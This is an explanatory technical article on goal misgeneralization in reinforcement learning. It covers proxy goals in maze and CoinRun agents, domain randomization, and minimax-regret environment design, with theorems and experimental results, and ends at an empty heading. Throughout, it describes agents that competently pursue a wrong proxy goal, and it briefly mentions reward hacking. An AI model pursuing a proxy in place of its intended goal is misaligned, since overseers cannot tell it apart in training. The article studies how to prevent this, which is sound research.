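# Adaptive Curricula and Unsupervised Environment Design as Sources of Goal-Disambiguating Episodes

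## What a goal-disambiguating episode is

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by reward. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. Developers who want an agent to cope with situations it has never met usually train it in many variants of an environment. This helps with skill but does not settle which goal the agent learns, because two different goals may call for the same behaviour in almost every variant. An agent that has learned the wrong goal then scores nearly as well as one that has learned the right goal.

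A goal-disambiguating episode is a run of training in a variant of the environment where the two goals can require different behavior. Such episodes may be rare. Adaptive curricula change the training material as the agent progresses. In unsupervised environment design, an automatic process keeps choosing or building new variants in response to the agent. Both kinds of method might find these episodes and make them common, without anyone knowing beforehand which wrong goal to look for.

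### Levels, policies and returns

A mouse in a maze will serve as the example throughout. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built the maze on a grid of 13 by 13 cells, each of which becomes a wall with a probability of one in four. The mouse starts somewhere in the grid and moves one cell at a time. Reaching a piece of cheese earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, nothing else earns anything, and after 128 steps the episode ends anyway. In most of the mazes the cheese lies in the top-left corner. (The design goes back to Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who put the cheese at the top right.)

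A level is one particular maze, with its walls, starting cell and cheese all in place. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis on training agents in generated worlds, calls the details that vary "free parameters", and setting them produces a level. The levels used in training are drawn from a probability distribution called the training distribution.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action given what it observes. This mouse observes the whole map, cheese included, so a mouse that misses the cheese does not do so for want of information. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's task as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also discount the rewards, so that each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ slightly below 1. The discounted sum is the return. For a policy π in a level θ, its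 expected value is

V(π; θ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

With a single reward of 1 at the end of a shortest path of d steps, the best possible return is γ^(d−1). The experiments used γ = 0.999, so a mouse 20 steps from the cheese can get at most 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.981. A mouse that never arrives gets 0, so missing the cheese lowers the return far more than taking a few extra steps to reach it.

### Two goals that look alike

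The true goal is for the mouse to reach the cheese, and the designer of the maze trains it with a reward for exactly that. The proxy goal is a different reward function, which gives a reward of 1 the first time the mouse steps into the top-left corner. The designer never trains the mouse on this function. It describes what the mouse may have learned, because going to the corner and going to the cheese produce the same path in most of the mazes.

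In writing on reward hacking, "proxy" also means a flawed reward that designers use in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classifies that problem as goal misspecification, and uses "goal misgeneralization" for a model that draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. This section is about the second problem, where the reward is correct.

Langosco and colleagues introduced goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent in a new environment still acts capably but gets low reward, because it appears to optimise a different reward function. They give two preconditions, neither of which guarantees the failure. First, training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, since otherwise the agent tends to memorise sequences of moves. Second, some proxy must correlate with the true goal in training and diverge from it later.

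An agent that misgeneralizes its goal remains competent, unlike one that simply stops coping in a new setting. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot past every obstacle and collected repeated penalties. Only the second case is goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended goal in the new setting. Its behaviour must fit the goal attributed to it, but it need not have a desire or an inner representation of a goal.

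A mouse that keeps running into walls in an unfamiliar maze shows a failure of capability, while one that navigates well but passes the cheese to reach an empty corner shows goal misgeneralization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested which kind of failure their policies showed. The failing policies still earned high returns when the cheese was in the corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, they scored well on a reward for reaching the corner, although they had never trained on that reward.

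In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) offer some evidence that "goal" is more than a figure of speech for networks this small. They trained agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, then put each agent in mazes with two objects, many of them unfamiliar, and recorded which it reached first. They fitted one score per object to some of these choices, and the scores predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Training had not required this consistency. The agents carried something like a ranking of objects into new mazes, and "goal" need not mean more than that here.

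### When a level tells the goals apart

How low must the reward be before the behaviour counts as misgeneralization? *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directed behaviour formally but leave "low reward" without a formal meaning. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid the difficulty by measuring a shortfall and setting a threshold for it. The shortfall is the regret, which is the best return that any policy could get in the level minus the return that this policy gets:

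G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Write Ṽ for the return under the proxy goal, and consider all the policies that are optimal for the proxy in a level θ. The level is **non-disambiguating** if every one of them is optimal for the true goal as well, and so has zero regret:

argmax Ṽ(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V(π; θ)

The level is **C-disambiguating**, for a chosen threshold C ≥ 0, if at least one of them has a true-goal regret greater than C:

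argmax Ṽ(π; θ) ⊄ { π : G(π; θ) ≤ C }

(Abdel Sadek and colleagues use "distinguishing" instead of "disambiguating".) These definitions treat the two goals asymmetrically. They concern whether training in the level can penalize a policy that follows the proxy at the expense of the true goal, not one that does the reverse.

Three mazes show how the definitions work.

Suppose the cheese is in the corner and the mouse starts 20 steps away. Any policy that is optimal for the proxy takes a shortest path to the corner, which is also a shortest path to the cheese, and gets 0.981. The level is non-disambiguating, so no amount of practice in it will teach the mouse that the corner doesn't matter.

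*Cheese elsewhere.* The cheese is again 20 steps from the mouse, but the corner is now 12 steps away in another direction. One policy that is optimal for the proxy walks to the corner and stays there until time runs out. Its return is 0, so its regret is 0.981 − 0 = 0.981. The level is C-disambiguating for any C below 0.981.

If walls seal off the cheese, every policy gets a return of 0, including one that heads for the corner. Since 0 is also the best possible return, every policy is optimal for the true goal. The level is therefore non-disambiguating, even when the cheese is not in the corner.

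Abdel Sadek and colleagues' full term is "possibly" distinguishing, and the second maze shows why they need the qualifier. The proxy rewards only the first visit to the corner, so a mouse that touches the corner and then goes on to the cheese is just as optimal under the proxy as one that stays in the corner. If the second leg takes 26 steps, the mouse reaches the cheese after 38 steps, with a return of 0.999³⁷, or about 0.964, and its regret is less than 0.02.

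| Regret on the true goal | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | Cheese unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the cheese, if there is a way | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| To the corner, then stay | 0 | 0.981 | 0 |
| To the corner, then on to the cheese | 0 | 0.018 | 0 |

So whether a level is disambiguating depends on the level and the pair of goals, whereas regret depends on the level and what the current policy does there. A mouse that already goes straight to the cheese has no regret in the second maze, even though that maze is disambiguating. A beginner that wanders the first maze until time runs out has a regret of 0.981 there, for reasons unrelated to goals. High regret may therefore indicate either a wrong goal or a lack of skill, which matters for any method that picks levels by regret.

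The threshold C matters little in this maze. No reachable cheese is more than 128 steps away, so the best return in a solvable level is at least 0.88, and for any C below that, every level is either C-disambiguating or strictly non-disambiguating. C matters more in environments where following the proxy goal only wastes time. In another environment that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, the mouse collects keys and earns reward by opening chests with them, while the proxy goal is simply to collect keys. A ten-step detour for a surplus key reduces the value of the next chest by about 1%. If that is the largest loss possible in a level, the level is not strictly non-disambiguating, but it is not C-disambiguating for any C of practical interest either.

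### The base fraction and the played fraction

The base fraction, α, is the share of C-disambiguating levels in the distribution from which training levels originally come, and β is their share in deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a "proxy-distinguishing distribution shift" as a move from α to a larger β. The worrying case is a shift from an α close to 0 to a β close to 1.

If α is 0.001, the mouse that goes to the corner and stays there loses at most 1 unit of return in one training level out of a thousand, so its average return is within 0.001 of the best possible. Few training runs would reveal a difference that small. If β is 1, the same mouse gets next to no return in deployment.

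At α = 0, training contains no evidence about which of the two goals is right. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies whether training can make AI systems report their beliefs honestly. It describes a closely related case, goal-environment ambiguity, in which the two goals have the same optimal policies in every training distribution. The paper proves that if a training method may output any agent that is fully capable in training, it may output one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. This shows only that the failure is possible. A particular learning algorithm might still lean towards the right goal, though not because of any evidence in its training.

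The fraction α is defined only relative to a particular proxy, so a designer who has not thought of the proxy cannot calculate it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues knew their α because they set it. They wrote one maze generator that puts the cheese in the corner and another that puts it anywhere, then varied the second generator's share of the mix from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison. The cheese is unreachable in about 7% of the second generator's mazes, so a nominal α of 1% is closer to 0.93%.

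Their approach does not require anyone to know the proxy, but it assumes that the agent can train in disambiguating levels once they are found, and that the reward in those levels is reliable. The second assumption is reasonable in the cheese example. As Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge, it is less safe when the designer never considered the rare situations while writing the reward.

The base fraction, α, describes the source of the levels, but an agent can train on a different mix. The played fraction, q, is the share of disambiguating levels among those the agent trains on. If training draws levels at random from the source, q equals α apart from chance variation. A typical run in the cheese maze lasted 200 million steps, split into stretches of 128, enough for roughly 1.6 million levels. With α at 0.00001, random drawing would supply about 16 disambiguating levels in the whole run.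 A generator, the part of an environment-design method that selects, edits or builds levels, can raise q well above α by repeating disambiguating levels or making more like them.

In theory, an ideal generator that always maximises regret can keep q high enough to be useful even when α is tiny. A real generator, however, must find or make a disambiguating level before it can repeat it, and must recognise the level's value from an estimate of regret. It is also unclear whether any fixed value of q can define "useful". Candidates include the 2% of altered levels that greatly improved results in the platform game CoinRun, and the minority fractions that researchers have measured in supervised learning. But each of these numbers describes a fixed training set, whereas q can change from one update of the agent to the next.

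## Sampling levels from a fixed distribution

The simplest way to train an agent in many levels is to fix a distribution in advance and sample every level from it. The played fraction q then stays at α, and the procedure does not compensate if α is too small.

### Domain randomization

This way of training is called domain randomization, a term from robotics. Robots learn slowly and can damage themselves by trying things at random, so developers prefer to train them in simulation. But simulations of friction, lighting and sensors are slightly inaccurate, and a program trained on them may fail on the real machine. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, tried to close this "reality gap" without a more accurate simulator, by varying the simulation so much that the real world might look to the program like one more variation.

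Their program was an object detector, not an agent. It estimated the position of a given object on a table from a single camera image, and it learned by supervised learning on labels from the simulator. For every training image, the simulator picked new positions and textures for the objects, new textures for the table, floor and robot, a new camera angle and new lights. It also added as many as ten distractor objects. The textures were deliberately crude, with only flat colours, gradients and checks. On real images the detectors were off by about 1.5 cm on average, and a robot using them picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

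Training helped the model handle only the kinds of variation it had included. When Tobin and colleagues left distractors out of the training images, the average error for an object alone on the table barely changed, going from 1.3 cm to 1.5 cm. With distractors on the real table, the error rose from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm, even though the training images still varied the textures, lights and camera.

*Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) describes the technique as randomizing the "non-essential aspects" of training and traces it to work by Jakobi in 1997. Jakobi advised completely randomizing the parts of the simulator that have no basis in reality and slightly randomizing the parts that do. A designer has to decide in advance what to vary, and one who has never noticed that the cheese is always in the corner is unlikely to vary its position.

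In reinforcement learning the procedure is a loop. In the version that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used for the mouse, each round goes as follows:

1. Draw 256 new levels from the fixed distribution.
2. Let the current policy act for 128 steps in each.
3. Update the policy on the resulting 32,768 steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, while limiting how far the policy moves in one update.
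4. Discard the levels and start again.

With α at 0.01, a batch of 256 contains two or three disambiguating levels on average. With α at 0.001, about three batches in four contain none, and the updates from those batches don't train the mouse to prefer the cheese to the corner.

### Widening the ranges automatically

Choosing the ranges by hand becomes tedious as the list of varied features grows. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated it at OpenAI. They describe each simulated environment by d numbers, such as the strength of gravity or the friction of a surface, and draw number i uniformly from a range with ends φᵢᴸ and φᵢᴴ. For the policy that controls the hand, every range starts with zero width, at a value calibrated to the real robot, so training begins in a single environment. The ranges then change by a simple rule:

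1. Pick one parameter at random and fix it at one end of its current range. Draw the others from their ranges as usual.
2. Run the policy there and record how many successes it has in the episode.
3. Once enough results have come in for that end of that range, average them. If the average reaches an upper threshold, move the end outward by a fixed step. If it is at or below a lower threshold, move the end inward.

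Ordinary training episodes, with every parameter drawn from its range, run alongside these tests. Akkaya and colleagues track the overall spread with a quantity they call ADR entropy, after automatic domain randomization:

H = (1/d) Σᵢ log(φᵢᴴ − φᵢᴸ)

The distribution is therefore not fixed, and the method is an early adaptive curriculum. The list of parameters does stay fixed. For the robot hand, this list covered the simulator's physics, delays and slack in the motors, random disturbances, observation noise, and the lighting, cameras and materials in the rendered images.

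Suppose a designer applied the method to the mouse and listed only two parameters, wall density and the distance from the mouse to the corner. The mazes would become more varied as the mouse improved, but the cheese would always be in the corner. The entropy could rise a long way while α stayed at 0. Disambiguating levels can appear only if the designer also lists the position of the cheese, or something that affects it.

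Even then, the rule withdraws levels in which the agent does badly, including those that could correct its goal. A mouse that runs to the corner and stays there will fail when the cheese is at the outer end of its range. The mouse's average then drops below the lower threshold, and the range shrinks back towards the corner. The mouse might still learn before this happens, because it gets some practice in these levels first and can easily run into cheese one cell from the corner by accident. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied this kind of method as a remedy for goal misgeneralization.

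### Moving the coin

The platform game CoinRun shows how little the number of levels alone helps to disambiguate the goal. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the game to measure how far agents memorise their training levels. The character starts at the far left, and the only reward comes from collecting a single coin at the far right. A program generates each level from a random number, so the supply is practically unlimited. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new ones, and a gap was still noticeable with 16,000 training levels. The best agents met a new level in every episode, around two million in all.

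The coin was at the right-hand end in all two million of those levels, so α was 0 for the proxy goal of reaching that end. The test levels came from the same generator, so the benchmark could detect memorisation but not a wrong goal.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the end. When the coin was elsewhere, the agents generally ran past it. Langosco and colleagues then trained new agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced the number of missed coins, and larger shares reduced it further. The researchers tested no shares between 0 and 2%, so the experiment does not show where the improvement begins. Even in the 2% condition, probably somewhat fewer than 2% of levels were disambiguating, because a randomly placed coin sometimes lies directly in the agent's path.

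To account for coins collected by chance, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would collect a coin it could not see. Agents trained without any randomly placed coins collected the coin slightly more often than this, which suggests that the coin influenced their behavior somewhat. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and ten runs per setting. Their agent scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or not.

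Two more experiments varied how far the object moved. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right of the maze and enlarged the region from size 1 to size 16. Agents became better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In Shah and colleagues' version of CoinRun, training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to collect coins anywhere.

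Disambiguating levels were not rare in either experiment, so these results are about coverage. In the CoinRun runs, the coin lay short of the end in most training levels. A plausible explanation for the maze result is that when the region is small, a mouse can run to the upper right and then look for the cheese, losing only a few steps. Such levels penalise the goal of reaching the exact corner but hardly penalise the goal of reaching that part of the maze. It is unclear why CoinRun agents generalised so much more easily, because the two experiments also differed in the game, the algorithm and whether the agent had a memory.

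### How a wrong goal can be nearly optimal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' first theorem shows what can go wrong when disambiguating levels are rare. Real training stops short of the best possible policy, so the theorem allows a margin of error, ε. Write V(π; Λ) for the average return of policy π over levels drawn from a distribution Λ. A policy is ε-optimal on Λ if

V(π; Λ) ≥ max over π′ of V(π′; Λ) − ε

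Assume returns lie between 0 and 1. A share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are C-disambiguating, and the rest are non-disambiguating. By the theorem, if α ≤ ε, there is a policy that is ε-optimal in training and optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, but whose true return in deployment is more than βC below the best possible.

The proof constructs such a policy one level at a time, which is possible because the agent observes which level it is in. In each C-disambiguating level, the policy follows a course that is optimal for the proxy but has a true-goal regret above C. Such a course exists by the definition of a C-disambiguating level. In every other level, the policy follows any course that is optimal for the proxy, which by definition is also optimal for the true goal. In training, its true-goal regret is zero in the non-disambiguating levels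 and at most 1 in each of the rest, so its average regret is at most α, and therefore at most ε. In deployment, its regret is above C in a share β of the levels, so its average regret is above βC.

Take α = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, and suppose that the cheese is always 20 steps from the mouse. A mouse that takes the shortest path to the cheese every time gets an average return of 0.981. One that always runs to the corner and stays there gets

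0.99 × 0.981 + 0.01 × 0 ≈ 0.971

This is within 0.01 of the best, so the second mouse is ε-optimal. A third mouse reaches the cheese in every maze but always takes ten steps too many, so its return is 0.999²⁹, which is also about 0.971. A designer who looks only at the average training return cannot distinguish the mouse with the wrong goal from the slightly clumsy mouse with the right one. If the cheese is never in the corner after deployment, the mouse with the wrong goal gets nothing, while the clumsy one still gets about 0.971.

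The theorem establishes only that a misgeneralizing policy exists within the margin. The clumsy mouse is also within it, and the theorem does not establish how likely training is to produce either one. That depends on the inductive bias of the network and the learning algorithm, meaning their tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the training equally well. Langosco and colleagues observed such a tendency directly when they trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line, then put them in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. Training had not favoured colour over shape, but the agents went for the yellow gem 89% of the time.

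A bound in the other direction follows from an identity that Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove. Since the agent observes the level, a single policy can be optimal in every level at once. The shortfall in a policy's average return is therefore exactly its average regret. Let G₁ be the average regret in the disambiguating training levels and G₀ the average regret in the others. For an ε-optimal policy,

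αG₁ + (1 − α)G₀ ≤ ε

Regret is never negative, so dropping the second term gives

G₁ ≤ ε/α

The theorem applies exactly when α ≤ ε, and in that range the right-hand side is at least 1, so the bound rules nothing out. With α = 0.01 and a smaller error of ε = 0.001, the average regret in disambiguating levels is at most 0.1. Missing the cheese in a level gives a regret of about 0.98, so the mouse can miss it in at most about one in ten of these levels.

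More generally, if each error costs at least c, then keeping errors to a share f of the disambiguating levels is guaranteed when

α ≥ ε/(f × c)

For f = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, a cost of 0.98 calls for an α of about 1%. If an error costs only 0.01, as a short detour for a surplus key might, the required α is 100%. No single fraction is safe for all environments and all levels of training. The bound also covers only disambiguating levels like those in training, and it does not extend to deployment levels of a new kind. (In the same paper, a second theorem replaces average return with worst-case regret, and α drops out of the guarantee.)

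### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three environments, modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues, to find out what training does in practice. The first, Cheese in the Corner, is the maze used as the example so far. The other two use the same grid. They also have a second generator that supplies the mostly disambiguating levels, and its share of the mix varies over the same range.

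| | Cheese in the Corner | Cheese on a Dish | Keys and Chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded in training | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the cheese | Opening chests |
| Proxy goal | Reaching the top-left corner | Reaching the dish | Collecting keys |
| Ordinary levels | Cheese in the corner | Cheese and dish in the same cell | 3 keys, 10 chests |
| Disambiguating levels | Cheese anywhere | Cheese and dish placed separately | 10 keys, 3 chests |
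| Training steps | 200 million | 200 million | 400 million |
| Share at which domain randomization worked | About 10% | About 1% | About 10% |

In Cheese on a Dish, reaching either object ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to the dish first can't get the cheese. The mouse observes the maze as a stack of grids, or channels, each marking the cells that contain one kind of thing. The cheese appears in one channel and the dish in six identical ones, because the two objects would otherwise be interchangeable and the researchers wanted agents to lean towards the dish.

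Keys and Chests levels divide less clearly into ordinary and disambiguating ones. Opening a chest uses up a key, and the episode ends once the mouse has opened as many chests as the numbers of keys and chests allow. When there are three keys, it makes sense to collect them all. When there are ten keys and three chests, seven of the keys are useless, and a mouse that collects them anyway delays its reward. How much it loses depends on where the keys are, so the division is only approximate.

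After training each policy, the researchers measured its average return in 256 levels from the second generator, which corresponds to a β close to 1. Policies trained with domain randomization misgeneralized in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests unless disambiguating levels made up at least about 10% of the training mix. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent misgeneralization.

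Ten per cent is a large share. Even at 1%, the mouse in Cheese in the Corner trained in more than 15,000 mazes from the second generator over a run and still misgeneralized. The 2% that helped so much in CoinRun would have been too little here. The experiments differ in too many ways to say why. For instance, Langosco and colleagues used a learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network, that was ten times higher.

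Between the extremes, the agents learned the right goal in some places and not in others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one policy from each setting in Cheese in the Corner, keeping the walls and starting cell fixed while placing the cheese in 122 positions. Policies trained with a higher α generally succeeded in more of these positions, but some had blind spots. In a separate test, the second generator placed the cheese only within a square around the corner, and the researchers varied its size. Domain randomization did poorly at every size, even when the square covered the whole maze. At the share of these levels used in that test, spreading the cheese more widely did not make up for their rarity.

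Longer training should help in theory, because it reduces ε. The researchers tested this in Cheese on a Dish, the environment where domain randomization had done best, by extending domain randomization's runs from 200 million steps to 1,500 million. At an α of 0.1%, the mouse gradually stopped misgeneralizing. By the end of a run it had trained in about 11,700 disambiguating levels, not far from the 15,600 in a 200-million-step run at 1%, so the total number of these levels may matter as much as their share in this environment. The lower α was below 0.1%, the less the extra training helped. Even after 1,500 million steps, domain randomization did not match the results of most of the regret-based methods after 200 million. These results come from three runs per setting.

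The thresholds seem to differ because of inductive bias. The reward lost through an error does not explain the difference, since a mouse that misses the cheese loses nearly all of its reward in both cheese environments, yet one environment needed about ten times the share of disambiguating levels that the other did. In a further test, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the number of channels showing the dish and left the mazes and the reward unchanged. With one channel, domain randomization was fairly robust even at small values of α. With more channels, it became much more likely to produce a mouse that went for the dish. The share of disambiguating levels that random sampling needs therefore depends partly on how conspicuous the proxy is to the agent. The regret-based methods, which raise q above α, performed about equally well however many channels showed the dish.

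## Choosing levels by regret: the objective and its guarantee

Random sampling gives the mouse the same mix of mazes whatever it has learned, so a mouse that ignores the cheese keeps training mostly in mazes where ignoring it does no harm. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed unsupervised environment design to adapt the mix to the agent, in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. In the version they recommend, the automatic process searches for levels where the agent's regret is high.

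### A game between agent and adversary

This kind of training is a two-player game. The agent chooses a policy π, and a second program, the adversary, chooses a distribution Λ over levels. The agent tries to minimize the average regret of π over levels drawn from Λ, written G(π; Λ), and the adversary tries to maximize it. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the adversary can do no better than to put all its weight on the level where π has the highest regret.

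When α is 0.001, the mouse that runs to the corner and stays there has an average regret of only about 0.001 under random sampling. An adversary that plays only mazes with the cheese moved raises that average to about 0.98, so the mouse loses nearly all its reward in every episode. The adversary doesn't need a description of the proxy goal to do this, because those mazes are the ones where this policy loses most.

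An exact regret maximiser would put the cheese right next to the mouse, on the side away from the corner. The best possible return there is 1, so the regret is 1, compared with 0.981 when the cheese is 20 steps away. Dennis and colleagues noticed that, in general, if faster success earns more, regret is highest in the easiest levels that the agent fails. Once the mouse has learned to take cheese beside it, regret is highest in mazes where the cheese is farther away, so the levels become harder as the mouse improves.

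Early in training, the mouse has high regret in ordinary mazes too, so high regret distinguishes the disambiguating levels only after the mouse has become good at the ordinary ones.

### The objective and the proof

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the agent's side of this game the minimax expected regret objective:

minimise over π: max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

Here Λ ranges over every distribution on the level space Θ, the set of all levels that the environment's free parameters can describe.

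Dennis and colleagues match ways of choosing training levels to rules for "decisions under ignorance", where the decision-maker has no probabilities for the possible situations. Uniform domain randomization corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all situations as equally likely. Training on the levels with the lowest return corresponds to Wald's maximin rule, and training on those with the highest regret corresponds to Savage's minimax regret rule, which is older than reinforcement learning.

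Since real training stops short of the exact minimum, Abdel Sadek and colleagues again allow a margin ε. Write R for the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve:

R = min over π′ of ( max over Λ of G(π′; Λ) )

A policy π is ε-optimal for the objective if its own worst-case regret is at most R + ε. Their second theorem states that every such policy is also ε-optimal for the true goal in deployment, for any deployment distribution Λ_D over the same level space:

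V(π; Λ_D) ≥ max over π′ of V(π′; Λ_D) − ε

The proof takes five steps.

1. The adversary could have chosen Λ_D. The policy's regret in deployment is therefore no higher than its worst-case regret: G(π; Λ_D) ≤ max over Λ of G(π; Λ).
2. Because π is ε-optimal for the objective, its worst-case regret is at most R + ε.
3. R is 0, because an agent that observes the level can follow a single policy that is optimal in every level, and that policy has zero regret under every Λ.
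4. Together, these steps give G(π; Λ_D) ≤ ε.
5. As with random sampling, average regret equals the shortfall in average return, so G(π; Λ_D) = max over π′ of V(π′; Λ_D) − V(π; Λ_D). Substituting this into step 4 and rearranging gives the theorem.

Step 3 needs care because the agent has to commit to one policy before the adversary picks a distribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' proof ends by showing only that, for each distribution taken separately, some policy has zero regret. The single policy they construct in an appendix, which is optimal everywhere, fills this gap. If the agent sees only part of the level, such a policy may not exist and some regret may be unavoidable. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by refining the objective.

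### What the bound covers

None of the five steps involves the fraction α, the training distribution, or the proxy goal. With a fixed distribution, a mouse that gets nothing in deployment was admitted whenever α ≤ ε. Minimax regret with ε = 0.01 excludes that mouse whether α is one in ten or one in a hundred thousand.

The adversary may also put all its weight on one maze, so the bound holds for each maze separately. The best return in any solvable maze is at least 0.88, so with ε = 0.01 the mouse can miss the cheese at most 0.01/0.88, or about 1.1%, of the time. If it always arrives, it can waste only about ten steps. In the earlier example, even the mouse that touches the corner before going to the cheese has a regret of 0.018, which is above ε, so it is too slow.

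Dennis and colleagues prove a related result for exact minimisers that does not require the agent to see the whole level. Suppose every outcome is either a success or a failure, and that returns within each class vary by less than the gap between the classes. If some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimax regret selects a policy that does so too. The cheese maze meets these conditions, since successes earn between 0.88 and 1 and failures earn 0. Keys and Chests fits them less well, because the mouse can open some chests and leave others.

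The same ε is therefore a much stricter bound here than under random sampling, because it limits the regret in the worst maze rather than an average dominated by ordinary mazes. The theorem does not show that any training method will achieve this bound.

A small regret also does not always mean little harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* makes the general point that a shortfall from the best possible return does not distinguish an agent that is merely imperfect from one that leaves things worse than if nobody had deployed it. A shortfall of 0.01 means a few wasted steps for the mouse, but the same fraction of the scale might include serious damage in a task with much higher stakes.

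### Imperfect adversaries and every possible shift

A real adversary will not find the very highest regret. Suppose that it settles on a distribution Λ₂, and that the regret of π on Λ₂ is within δ of the highest regret any distribution could give. Suppose also that π is within ε of the lowest regret that any policy could have on Λ₂. That lowest regret is 0, so

G(π; Λ_D) ≤ max over Λ of G(π; Λ) ≤ G(π; Λ₂) + δ ≤ ε + δ

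The deployment shortfall is therefore at most ε + δ, and the guarantee worsens in proportion to the adversary's error. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a similar bound of ε + η for a game in which the agent moves first and the adversary's reply to each policy is within η of the best one.

A small error weakens the bound only slightly. But suppose a generator has never come across a maze with the cheese outside the corner. Against the mouse that runs to the corner, all its levels give a regret near 0, while the highest possible regret is 1. So δ is close to 1 and the bound guarantees almost nothing. α can then matter again in practice, because it determines how soon a generator that takes its levels from the original distribution can find a disambiguating one.

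Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that any objective that protects the agent equally well must lead to the same policies. If a policy is within ε of the best return on every distribution over the level space, its worst-case regret is at most ε. Since R is 0, the policy is therefore ε-optimal for minimax expected regret. The theorem gives the converse, so the policies that are robust to every shift are exactly the ε-optimal minimax regret policies. Another training method may still happen to produce one, and a designer who expects only one particular shift may not need one.

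### An adversary that minimises return

It might seem simpler for the adversary to pick the levels where the agent gets the lowest return. It would not have to know the best possible return, and a mouse that runs to the corner does get a low return when the cheese is elsewhere. The agent's objective would then be

maximise over π: min over Λ of V(π; Λ)

If walls seal off the cheese in even one maze in the level space, every policy has a worst-case return of 0, so the mouse that runs to the corner is as good a solution as any other. A regret-maximising adversary gains nothing from choosing a sealed maze, because regret there is also 0.

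Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a more general version. Let c be the lowest value, across all levels, of the best possible return. A policy can be optimal for this objective even if it gets only the smallest possible return that is at least c in levels the adversary doesn't play. Removing the sealed mazes would fix this for the cheese, since c would then be at least 0.88 and the mouse would have to reach the cheese nearly every time. It would help less in Keys and Chests. If some level has only one chest within reach, c is at most 1, and the agent has no incentive to earn more than 1 in levels where it could open three chests.

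Abdel Sadek and colleagues made three generators choose levels by low return instead of estimated regret, their usual criterion. Each generator keeps a buffer of levels to reuse. In Cheese in the Corner, unsolvable mazes filled about 80% of the buffer at most values of α, although they make up about 18% of the ordinary generator's mazes. Their share of the buffer fell to about 50% as mazes with the cheese elsewhere became more common in the source, probably because walls seal off a corner more easily than an interior cell.

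The resulting agents failed even in ordinary levels, both in this environment and in Keys and Chests. The researchers suspect that many of the training levels never gave the agents any reward to learn from. Generators that chose levels by regret quickly dropped the unsolvable mazes.

Dennis and colleagues had seen a similar collapse with a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop while an adversary twists its joints. Over 300 rounds of training, they raised the adversary's strength from a tenth of the robot's own until the two were equal. At full strength, the return-minimising adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of the run, while an adversary rewarded for regret kept the task feasible. The damage was smaller in their mazes, where agents trained against a return-minimising adversary were about as capable as agents trained on random mazes.

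### Levels outside the level space

The guarantee covers only distributions over Θ. Suppose the maze program has no parameter for the position of the cheese and always puts it in the corner. The mouse that runs to the corner then has zero regret in every level, so it is an exact minimax regret policy, but it will fail if the cheese is somewhere else after deployment. A designer who uses regret must therefore still make the right features variable, as with domain randomization, but doesn't need to make the important combinations common.

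A level can belong to Θ even if the original distribution never produces it. When α = 0, mazes with the cheese elsewhere have zero probability under the original distribution, but the theorem still covers them if the parameters can describe them. In practice, the generator also needs a way to reach these mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that a generator could prevent misgeneralization at α = 0 if it could edit a maze by moving the cheese. Generators that could not move it had no disambiguating levels to choose from.

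They expect wide level spaces to come from simulators and from learned models that generate environments. If every level available before deployment is non-disambiguating, the agent may need another kind of help, such as a way to recognise an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert what to do.

### Levels where the reward is wrong

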